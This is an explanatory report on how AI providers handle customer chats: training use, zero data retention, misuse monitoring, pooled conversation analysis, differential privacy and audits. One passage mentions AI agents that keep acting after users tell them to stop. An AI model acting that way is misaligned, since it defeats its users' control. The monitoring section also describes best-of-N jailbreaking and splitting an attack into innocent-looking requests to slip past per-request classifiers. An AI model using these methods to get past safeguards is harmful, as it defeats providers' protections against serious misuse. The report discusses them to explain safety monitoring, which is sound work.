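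In a small field, the idea can also identify its author. If only a few people work on forced blow-ups with smooth forces, a specialist who saw an anonymous draft on the subject could probably guess who wrote it. Research POP raises a related concern that a handful of people who keep returning to an unusual problem may stand out in pooled chats.

Rewriting a chat doesn't necessarily protect the ideas in it. A company might turn a long conversation into a practice problem in which a model must prove a particular inequality. The problem may share no sentences with the chat, but it still gives away the main idea if the hard part was realising which inequality to prove. Records of failed attempts can also be valuable to a rival, because they show which approaches to skip.

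De-identification may make it harder for researchers to find out whether their chats were used. If a company has destroyed the link between an account and the text taken from it, its staff can no longer look up what a particular user contributed. This would explain why OpenAI "cannot rule out" a contribution from Buckmaster and Alpöge, though the company has not said whether it is the reason. OpenAI could still search its training data for distinctive formulas from their drafts. The search would probably find copied passages but could easily miss a rewritten problem.

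### The evidence that would settle it

TNW listed facts that could resolve the Navier–Stokes dispute: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI was allowed to train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. Thom's complaint calls for similar evidence about Astra's training data. The table lists the main records and who holds them.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
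|---|---|---|
| Type of account and dated history of its settings | Whether the provider was allowed to train on a chat | The provider; the user may have screenshots or receipts |
| Drafts and exported chats with dates | What the researcher knew and typed, and when | The researcher |
| Dated training snapshots, meaning saved copies of the model and its training data | Whether the chat existed in time to affect the model | The provider |
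| Data lineage records, which trace each training item back to its source | Whether the chat, or something made from it, entered the training data | The provider |
| Access logs | Whether staff or agents opened the chat | The provider |
| Prompts and agent logs | Whether a person steered the model towards the idea, and what the agents read | The provider |

The records are most useful in combination. In Thom's case, the settings show that chats before 29 June may have been eligible. If OpenAI had stopped collecting chats for Astra's training in March, nothing he typed from April onwards could have reached the model through training. If it was still collecting them in June, only the lineage records could show whether it had collected his. Even if it had, working out whether his chats had made any difference would be a hard statistical problem.

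Snapshots and lineage records could also rule out training on the researchers' chats as an explanation for the result, if they showed that no chat from Buckmaster or Alpöge had entered the training data, directly or in rewritten form. The prompts and agent logs would then help distinguish a detailed tip from a vague rumour, and the use of published papers from a fresh discovery. This evidence would be imperfect, because a model can't reliably identify or report where its ideas came from. OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking for the non-sofic group, which may show how the argument developed but not which training texts made it possible.

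OpenAI says that before publishing, it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used and, later, the proof. Buckmaster's account of the calls suggests why a complete record matters. He says OpenAI staff first showed him one prompt and told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement. As corrections came in over the team's internal chat, he learned that a whole team had been involved and had tried easier problems first. OpenAI's announcement describes those steps openly. But the prompts show only what people told the model during the project, and the unanswered question was what it had learned beforehand.

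A company has legitimate reasons not to publish the rest, because training records can contain other users' chats and reveal how it builds its models. An independent examiner could inspect the records in confidence but would still have to rely on the company to hand over all of them.

Research POP advises researchers to keep a record of their AI use outside the provider's platform, which can help establish when an idea arose. A dated copy of the training setting and the account's terms would also help. With these, Mestre could show what his team knew and what it had told Claude, but he would still need Anthropic's records to find out whether any of it had been used to train the model.

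## What do business terms and zero data retention guarantee?

Hospitals, universities and companies can get more protection than a setting that controls whether their data is used for training. Their contracts may limit how long the provider keeps prompts, specify where it stores them, or let the customer hold an encryption key. Some customers also get zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing a request, apart from listed exceptions. Some of these terms change what the provider's machines do, while others are only promises about how the company will behave.

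### What a paying organisation gets

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has promised not to train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. The promise also covers the business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Technically, this is the same setting as the consumer opt-out, but with training off by default. Business customers can't check that OpenAI keeps the promise any better than consumers can. Individuals can also open API accounts, so they can get this default without going through an employer.

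Organisations can also sign a data processing agreement, in which the provider agrees to handle personal data only on the customer's instructions. European law requires one when a company hands personal data to a supplier for processing. The agreement creates legal duties, such as reporting breaches, but doesn't itself change anything on the server. It applies to a patient's discharge letter, but an unpublished proof contains almost no personal data, so a university would have to rely on the confidentiality clause in its main contract to protect it.

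Administrators of some plans can decide how long the provider keeps chats. As of January 2026, OpenAI offered this for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. Software deletes the chats, but the customer sees only that they have disappeared from view. Business plans don't always mean shorter storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of 4 December 2026, describes a compliance service that lets employers retrieve records of staff use. The service stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions from employees' own machines for six years, unless the organisation has set another period or has zero data retention for those sessions.

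US law requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a supplier that handles its patient records. Eligible Anthropic customers can accept a standard BAA online. Anthropic's API then returns an error for most features outside the agreement, such as running code on Anthropic's servers. A BAA still allows the provider to store data, as long as it encrypts the data and restricts and logs access. ZDR and a BAA can cover different features. For example, Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages can qualify for ZDR, but the BAA does not cover it.

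### Keeping customers apart

Providers usually run many customers' requests on the same machines and rely on software to keep the data apart. This is called logical separation.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in AI tool systems, describes the usual way to keep customers' data separate. Every request carries a token identifying the customer, and each component checks the token before releasing any data. The protection fails if any component skips the check. Microsoft uses a similar label, the customer's resource ID, to separate the prompts it stores for abuse review.

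Outsiders have tested one part of this separation, the caches that speed up a prompt with the same beginning as an earlier one. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues sent long strings of random letters from one account, then sent strings with the same beginning from another and timed the responses. They tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight, including seven where one customer's prompt could speed up a stranger's. In principle, a stranger could therefore check whether somebody had recently sent a particular text. OpenAI was one of the seven, but the sharing affected its model that converts text to numbers for search, while its chat model shared the cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

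Providers can prevent matches between accounts by mixing a different secret value into each account's cache labels. According to *Where the Savings Go* (2026), this doesn't separate people who share an account, such as a thousand people using an app that runs on one API account.

Dedicated hardware runs one customer's requests on machines that no other customer uses. This removes the risk from other customers sharing the machines, but it costs more because the machines sit idle when the customer isn't using them. The provider's staff still run the machines, so dedicated hardware doesn't by itself stop them from reading or logging prompts.

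### Choosing a region

Data residency is a commitment to keep customer content in a chosen part of the world. As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI offered API customers storage in ten regions but could run models in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British hospital that chooses the UK gets storage there, but OpenAI may process its letters and temporarily store them in another region. The commitment doesn't cover account details, usage statistics or support requests. OpenAI charges 10% extra for data residency with newer models, and customers choosing a region outside the US need approval for stricter retention terms.

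Microsoft also distinguishes between storage and processing. If a customer picks a "Global" deployment, Microsoft stores data in the chosen geography but may process prompts anywhere it runs the model. Customers can verify that their software sends requests to a regional address or selects a regional deployment, but they can't see which machine ran the model. The region can affect which country's laws apply, but it doesn't by itself prevent staff elsewhere from opening a file.

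### Customer-controlled keys

A customer-controlled key is an encryption key without which nobody can read the stored content. OpenAI offers this for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, and its overview, as of 2 December 2026, describes the steps:

1. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the customer's stored content with it.
2. It asks the customer's key service, usually at a cloud company, to encrypt the data key under a master key that OpenAI never sees.
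3. It stores the encrypted data key beside the content.
4. To read the content later, it asks the customer's service to decrypt the data key.

OpenAI keeps decrypted data keys in memory to save time. If the customer withdraws permission, these copies expire within about an hour, and after that neither OpenAI nor the customer can read the stored content. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* warns that nobody can recover the data and advises customers to test this in a sandbox, a trial workspace with nothing valuable in it.

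This is one of the few business terms whose technical effect the customer can observe. After an hour, old conversations should no longer open, and OpenAI says customers can see in their own cloud logs when it uses the key. The logs are only a rough guide to access, because OpenAI can open many files with one data key held in memory. A request for the key also doesn't show whether the person who wanted the file worked for the hospital or for OpenAI.

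Even when a customer controls the encryption key, OpenAI's systems can decrypt the content whenever they need it until the customer withdraws permission, and the model still works on plain text. The key therefore protects old files better than the prompt being processed now. It also may not cover every copy. For example, Google does not use customers' keys to encrypt the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring.

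### One request under three settings

Suppose a hospital's software sends a discharge letter to OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for generating text. Safety classifiers check the letter and the model writes its response in the same way under all three of OpenAI's retention settings, which differ in what the servers store afterwards. The table uses OpenAI's terms as of 23 November 2026.

| | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
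|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring log | May include the letter, response and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | Leaves out the letter and response | Leaves out the letter and response |
| Saved response | At least 30 days, unless the software sets "store" to false | At least 30 days, unless the software sets "store" to false | Not saved, even if the software sets "store" to true |
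| Encrypted cache on the model's machine | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| File uploaded separately for reuse | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR) both exclude "customer content" from the safety logs, though the logs may still contain derived information, such as a classifier's result. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves features that depend on storage working normally, so a hospital that chose it but forgot to turn off the "store" setting would still leave a copy of each response with OpenAI for a month. ZDR overrides that setting.

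Customers need OpenAI's approval for either option. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff cannot review ZDR customers' content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

### What "zero" leaves out

Features that depend on application state, such as saved conversations and batches of requests, may still store content when zero data retention is on. OpenAI keeps objects made with its Assistants feature until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days and data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days.

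A customer can lose ZDR coverage by accident when updating software. Recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool filter results by running code, and ZDR does not cover code execution. A developer who switches to one of these versions has to turn off the filtering to stay covered.

Caches are another exception. Anthropic holds cached data only in memory. Google caches data by default for up to 24 hours and, for some models, moves it to disk when memory runs out, according to *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* as of 30 October 2026. Customers can turn off the disk storage or the whole cache.

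OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even under ZDR, because the law requires it to report such material. The classifier wouldn't normally flag the discharge letter, but it could flag a clinical photograph of a child by mistake, and a reviewer would then see the photograph.

Anthropic's exception for flagged content is much broader. If its safety systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and responses for up to two years despite ZDR. Anthropic also keeps the classifier results. A rule it introduced in June 2026 normally requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models. OpenAI may withdraw particular models from a customer's ZDR terms after written notice. But it has also developed automated monitoring, called Private Safety Processing, that is meant to work with ZDR.

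Finally, the model may pass text to an outside tool. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other services, and OpenAI warns that each MCP server follows its own retention policy. When Gemini uses Google Search to support a response, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. When it uses Google Maps, Google stores prompts and responses for 30 days. Customers can avoid this storage only by not using those features. A search query alone can reveal a mathematician's idea, even if the draft never leaves the model's server.

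### Four providers compared

The table compares ZDR for API customers as of 21 November 2026, using the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google terms above and *Zero data retention* from Mistral, a French provider.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Customers that OpenAI approves | Customers that Anthropic approves, one organisation at a time | Customers who avoid or turn off each feature that stores data and are exempt from abuse logging | Pay-as-you-go customers whose reason Mistral accepts |
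| Main exclusions | Stored conversations, files, batches, fine-tuning | Files, batches, code execution, most chat products, most capable models | Search and Maps grounding, saved interactions, Deep Research | Files, batches, agents, conversations, preview models |
| What may remain | Cache for up to 24 hours; flagged images | Flagged content for up to two years; classifier results; short-lived cache | Cache for up to 24 hours, unless turned off | No exceptions listed for covered requests |
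| Where the customer can check | Data Retention tab | Privacy controls | A command that shows the cache setting | Admin privacy settings |

Zero data retention (ZDR) at Google depends on several conditions rather than a single setting. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from ordinary abuse logging by default. Under the standard online terms, Google may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. Google also uses the term loosely for one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log that model's prompts and responses for 30 days, but says this meets ZDR standards for master-agreement customers because the logs stay in the customer's own environment and nobody at Google reviews them.

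Small customers may struggle to get ZDR at all. As of February 2026, Google's *Abuse monitoring* gave a 55-day storage period for the Gemini Developer API, a simpler service than its enterprise platform. Google's documentation describes ZDR for this service, but a business user called T_tax wrote in the thread *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API* that they could not find out how to apply. More than a dozen others joined the thread, including one from a service that assesses schoolchildren's essays. Google's staff sent some of them private messages and recommended the enterprise platform for customers who wanted more control.

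### When another company sells the model

Customers can also use models through a cloud company. The terms then depend on who runs the service, which isn't always obvious from the name of the model or platform. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, applies its own data protection terms and doesn't make prompts available to OpenAI. But when a customer uses Claude through the same Microsoft platform, Anthropic processes the data. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, with different retention terms.

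The model's maker can still influence the terms. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic decides which customers can have ZDR for Claude. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic before they could use Claude Fable 5. Under the October version, AWS no longer shares the prompts but may review them itself. A hospital that approved Bedrock in June would have been relying on outdated terms by October.

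Even the companies' current pages can conflict. As of 23 November, Google told customers that they must share data with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 on its platform. According to Anthropic's page of 4 December, the retained data stays in Google's environment. One page may be out of date, but a customer would need to ask which rule applies.

A gateway gives developers access to many providers through one account, but it also adds another company that handles their data. As of September 2026, Vercel's *AI Gateway Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* promises that the gateway deletes prompts and responses after each request and sends ZDR requests only to providers that have committed to ZDR. It describes those commitments as "self-reported". Anyone who buys credits can use the option, so it may be the easiest way for a lone mathematician to get ZDR terms, but the user has to trust both Vercel and the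 provider it selects.

An app built on an API has its own storage. Suppose the hospital buys a letter-writing app whose developer has ZDR with OpenAI. The developer can still save every letter in its own database, send copies to an analytics company or leave them in an error log. OpenAI's ZDR terms don't cover any of those copies, and the hospital usually has no contract with OpenAI to enforce. The hospital needs retention terms from the developer and a list of every supplier that receives the text.

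### What a customer can check

The contract is the best place to start, because the provider usually can't change it as easily as a help page. Customers should also check that the setting covers the right account, since Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation and AWS applies its retention setting to one region at a time. A team that opens a new account or switches region may lose protection without noticing.

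Most services show the current retention setting. OpenAI has a retention tab, and Microsoft shows a "ContentLogging" value of "false" for customers approved to turn off storage for abuse monitoring. Customers can use these displays to check whether somebody forgot to enable a control. But the displays only show the setting the provider's system has on record, and a bug could still cause a separate program to write a log.

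Customers can also test whether the service refuses features that need storage. With AWS's strictest setting, Bedrock rejects requests to save a response and blocks models that require retention. These refusals are evidence that the setting has taken effect. A successful request is less informative, because many providers leave it to the customer to avoid features that zero data retention doesn't cover. Anthropic warns that "a request that succeeds isn't proof of coverage".

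Another test is to try to retrieve a response that the provider should not have saved. If this works, the provider saved it. The provider may still have a copy even if the attempt fails, because AWS warns that data from some models is kept for safety review and the customer can't retrieve it.

None of these tests can show whether a server wrote the discharge letter to a log. Gu and colleagues could detect caches from outside only because cached text changed the speed of later responses, and a log file doesn't have to change anything the customer can measure. Zero data retention is therefore normally a contractual promise, and a customer who wants evidence that the provider is honoring it has to rely on someone with access to the provider's systems.

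## Can a provider watch for misuse without reading or keeping the text?

Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers score each request as it arrives, and the provider then discards the text. This can catch a request that is dangerous on its own, such as one for ready-made malware, but software can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that their ZDR customers needed this kind of monitoring too. Anthropic at first required those customers to let it keep their text for 30 days if they wanted to use its most capable models. OpenAI developed a system that leaves the text under the customer's control, and Anthropic has since moved towards a similar design.

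### Misuse that one request doesn't show

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A monitor with a record of earlier requests could detect the repetition after a few dozen attempts.

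Attackers can also split a job into innocent-looking parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Sometimes thieves use a customer's stolen login details to misuse its account. OpenAI also wants to detect AI agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop.

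A provider could try to watch for misuse by storing only its classifiers' scores instead of the text. A sudden rise in blocked requests would expose a crude attack. But the scores reflect only what the classifiers were built to detect at the time, so a provider that learned of a new kind of attack in June couldn't search May's scores for it.

It is also hard to tell an attack from a false alarm using scores alone. Suppose ten requests in every ten million belong to a serious attack, and a classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. For every ten real alarms, it would raise about 10,000 false ones. A person or a more careful model would have to read the text to find the real ones.

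Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information. Gogia thinks the two companies disagree mainly about how much of the original text to keep and who should hold it.

### Customers who can't let the provider keep it

Many organisations have made promises to other people about their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 of them. Rules tightly limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at an AI company may not be allowed to read them. If a new supplier stores such data, a bank may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts.

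Some customers have stronger reasons than others to refuse storage. A hospital's business associate agreement can allow it, so a hospital that refuses may be following its own policy. A law firm that has promised a client that no outsider will hold the file can't allow storage without breaking that promise. A mathematician has no duty of secrecy, but has good reason not to leave drafts for a month with a company that may be working on the same problem.

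The safety argument is strongest for models that could help with a serious attack and for customers the provider knows little about. It is weaker for a large bank, which already monitors its own staff and has the people to investigate an alert.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to what it calls covered models. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep those terms only by staying with other Claude models. Nothing changed for consumers,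 because Anthropic already stored their chats.

As of July 2026, Anthropic said that none of its staff could read the retained conversations by default. If automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of access. Anthropic said that training on business data was not the reason for the retention rule.

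These are fairly strict controls, but many customers still objected. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses. Under EFS, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. As The Stack pointed out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

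This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or a stolen password. It is less useful if the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the flag. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say what signal, if any, it receives.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) reported on 23 November that Anthropic was opening EFS to eligible customers as a public beta. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications, but it may withdraw this option. For everyone else, the default is still at least 30 days of storage.

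### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as a contrast to Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's announcement explains the general design, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy dated 30 September, adds details from OpenAI's guide for developers. For a customer with ZDR, the system works like this:

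1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account and can add its own encryption key.
2. The model responds to a request, and classifiers check that request by itself, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
3. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
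4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. They have to decrypt the text to do so, and if the customer has added a key, OpenAI's key alone is not enough.
6. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.
7. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

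The last step could force a customer to disclose confidential data. If the system mistakes a drug company's unpublished research for work on a weapon, OpenAI's staff can't spot the mistake because they can't see the text, so the company may have to reveal its research to clear its name. Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing (PSP) to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. By 23 November, OpenAI offered "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" in its API documentation and referred customers to the technical white paper it had promised for September. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

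The documentation also describes what can happen if OpenAI stops allowing a customer to use a particular model with ZDR. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read flagged content.

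| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer | OpenAI |
| What they hold | All prompts and responses | Activity data for monitoring | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Flagged and sampled exchanges |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | Nobody, unless the law requires it |

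### What stops the scanner from doing more?

OpenAI promises that its personnel can't see the text, but its software can still read it. Once a program has decrypted a mathematician's drafts, it could also summarise them, copy them into a training set or search them for promising ideas, all without anyone reading them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this, but the main safeguards against it are the contract, the company's internal controls and the employees who would have to write or approve the code.

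Restricting alerts to a small set of fixed values would strongly limit what they could reveal, if something outside the provider enforced the restriction. With 20 categories and five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts. Each carries less than seven bits of information, which is less than one typed character usually takes up and too little to contain a mathematical proof. Without outside enforcement, though, the customer has to trust that the software sends nothing else. The choice of categories also matters, because an alert that meant "unusual mathematical research" would tell a provider which customers to watch without revealing any of their text.

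Customers can check more under these systems than under ordinary ZDR. Cloud storage and key services can log each time someone reads a file or uses a key. If a provider's software opened the same record 40 times, the customer could ask why. The customer could also withdraw the key, though it would probably lose access to the model. To test the system, it could send a harmless prompt that is likely to trigger a classifier, then confirm that an encrypted record appears in its storage and expires after 30 days.

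These checks apply only to the stored copy. The customer's logs don't show what happens to the original prompt on the provider's servers, or what the scanner does with a record after decrypting it. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible but thinks verifying it is the hard part. An outside auditor could inspect the scanner's code, and remote attestation could help show that the server runs that code.

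### Studying conversations in bulk

Providers also analyse conversations to learn what people use AI for. The best-known public example is Clio, a system that Anthropic researchers described in December 2024. It was meant to show patterns across many conversations without anyone having to read them. It works in several stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and summarises it, with instructions to leave out personal details.
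2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

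The researchers ran Clio on a million Claude conversations and found that programming was among the most common uses. They also used it to help find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Pooled analysis can therefore help with safety as well as product research.

Clio's filters have the same weakness as other de-identification methods. A summary of a proof can leave out every personal detail and still mention the step that makes the proof work.

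### Three specialists on a rare problem

Suppose three mathematicians are studying whether a smooth outside force can make a fluid blow up, and each has 40 chats about it with the same chatbot in a month. The provider runs a system like Clio that reports only groups with at least 20 accounts. The 120 chats are so similar that the system puts them in a group of their own. It then drops the group because it has only three accounts, so the analysts never learn that it existed.

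If the system required 100 conversations instead of 20 accounts, the group would pass, and the report might include a line such as "constructing forced blow-up solutions, 120 conversations". A specialist could probably guess who the group's three members were, and a rival might treat the line like a rumour and start work on the problem.

The result also depends on how broad the groups are. With larger groups, the 120 chats might end up in a group of 5,000 about differential equations, most of them homework. They would make up 2.4% of that group, and its description would probably not mention them.

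Even when the system leaves the three specialists out of the report, it has already summarised and grouped their chats. Anyone who controlled the software could list the smallest groups instead of the largest, and that list of rare topics would probably include a good deal of unpublished research.

A safety team has a legitimate reason to want such a list, because three people planning a biological attack would also look like a small group of accounts with an unusual interest. A minimum group size hides them as well as the mathematicians, so a provider that wants to catch them can't rely on pooled reports alone.

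### What differential privacy would add

A fixed minimum size can reveal information about individuals. Suppose the minimum is 20 accounts and a rival knows that 19 are discussing a topic. If the next report includes that topic for the first time, the rival learns that another person has joined the discussion.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that the results reveal little about whether any one person's data was included. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S:

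P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a report that had a 1% chance of appearing without the mathematician's chats would have at most a 2.7% chance of appearing with them.

In the example above, the provider could add noise to the number of accounts in each group before comparing it with the minimum of 20. With a standard kind of noise for ε = 1, the three specialists' group would have about a 1 in 50 million chance of appearing. A group of 19 or 20 accounts might appear or not, so the rival could no longer draw a firm conclusion. (Systems that publish the names of groups usually give a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows for a tiny chance of failure.)

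The guarantee covers one person's data, so it is weaker for people who share a secret. For three collaborators, the factor is e^(3ε). With ε = 1 that is about 20, so their combined chats could raise the chance of a revealing report from 1% to 20%. The guarantee also weakens with each report. In the worst case, 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 protect no better than one report at ε = 52, which is practically no protection. A provider therefore has to limit the total ε across all its reports, and a customer should ask for that total as well as the ε for one report.

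In June 2025 Google researchers described Urania, which applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. It uses a differentially private method to group conversations and noisy counts to choose keywords for each group. A language model then describes the group from the keywords, without seeing the conversations. In the researchers' simple privacy test, Urania did better than a pipeline modelled on Clio. Such methods lose detail, because noise that hides individuals also tends to hide small topics.

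Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the published results. It doesn't stop the provider's software from reading the original chats, and a provider that keeps those chats can still analyse them in other ways. Differential privacy also can't do the main job of PSP or EFS, because a safety monitor has to pick out a particular account, and the technique is designed to make that difficult.

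## What can auditors, regulators and courts enforce or override?

Customers can't inspect a provider's systems themselves, but auditors can if the provider invites them. Regulators can demand records and punish false promises. Courts can award damages for a broken contract, but they can also order a provider to keep or hand over text that it had promised to delete.

### What an audit covers

Business customers in the United States usually ask for a SOC 2 report, a format set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines the provider's controls, the procedures and software meant to protect data. For example, a program might delete logs after 30 days, or a rule might require a manager to approve each request to open a customer's files. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether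 they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

The provider decides most of what a SOC 2 report covers, including the products and the period, and it picks the accounting firm. Security is the only compulsory category of the five, so confidentiality and privacy are optional. A report may therefore cover the API but not the consumer chatbot, or test defences against hackers but not whether the provider deletes prompts on time. The provider can also leave out its suppliers' controls, such as those of the cloud company that owns the machines.

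Many providers are also certified against standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards cover how a company manages a subject, including who is responsible for it and how they assess risks and correct mistakes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The company defines which offices, products and activities the certificate covers.

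| | What the auditor examines | What the reader usually receives |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the chosen controls worked during the period | A full report, under a confidentiality agreement, with each test and any failures |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | A short certificate stating the scope |
| ISO 27701 | How it manages personal data | A short certificate stating the scope |
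| ISO 42001 | How it manages the development and use of AI | A short certificate stating the scope |

A hospital can learn much more from the SOC 2 report than from the certificates, because it can check in the report whether the auditor tested deletion and how. None of the four sets a maximum storage period for prompts or forbids training on them, so a provider that openly trains on every chat could pass all four.

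### What a sample can find

Auditors mostly test controls rather than individual records. If a deletion program runs every night, an auditor might pick 25 nights from the year and check that the program finished on each one. This can be good evidence, because one program may handle millions of records the same way. But the check doesn't cover copies the program never touches, such as an error log accidentally left off the auditor's list.

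Suppose instead that an auditor checks individual requests made under zero data retention (ZDR) and searches the provider's storage for copies of each one. If the provider wrongly keeps 1 record in 10,000, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a provider's system wrongly stores 1 in 10,000 prompts, an auditor who samples 60 requests has about a 0.6% chance of finding one. The auditor would need to sample about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance. If all 60 are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. At ten million requests a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave 1,000 prompts on the provider's disks every day.

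The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly. Real faults often cluster in one region or follow one software update, so an auditor who knows where to look could have a much better chance of finding them than the formula predicts, while one who samples the wrong month could miss them entirely. An auditor with enough access could also automate the work by sending 30,000 marked test requests through the service and searching every disk for them. This is technically simple but goes well beyond the tests in an ordinary SOC 2 audit.

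### The Delve allegations

An audit is also only as reliable as the people who carry it out. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the start-up Delve of selling fake compliance (*Delve*, 2026). Delve sold software meant to help companies pass SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits quickly. According to DeepDelver, it fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and firms posing as US-based auditors approved the reports without real checks. Delve denied the accusations.

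According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, much of the evidence came from a public spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* states that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and that all 259 Type II reports claimed the company had had no security incidents.

The identical wording is suspicious but not conclusive, since auditors often reuse templates. How suspicious the clean records are depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each of the 259 companies had a 5% chance of an incident it should have reported, the chance that none of them had one is about 1 in 600,000. If the chance was 2%, because most incidents are too minor to report, it rises to about 1 in 190. The allegation that conclusions were written before the auditor had seen any evidence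 is, if true, much more serious than the identical wording or the clean records. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the claims but thought them specific enough to take seriously.

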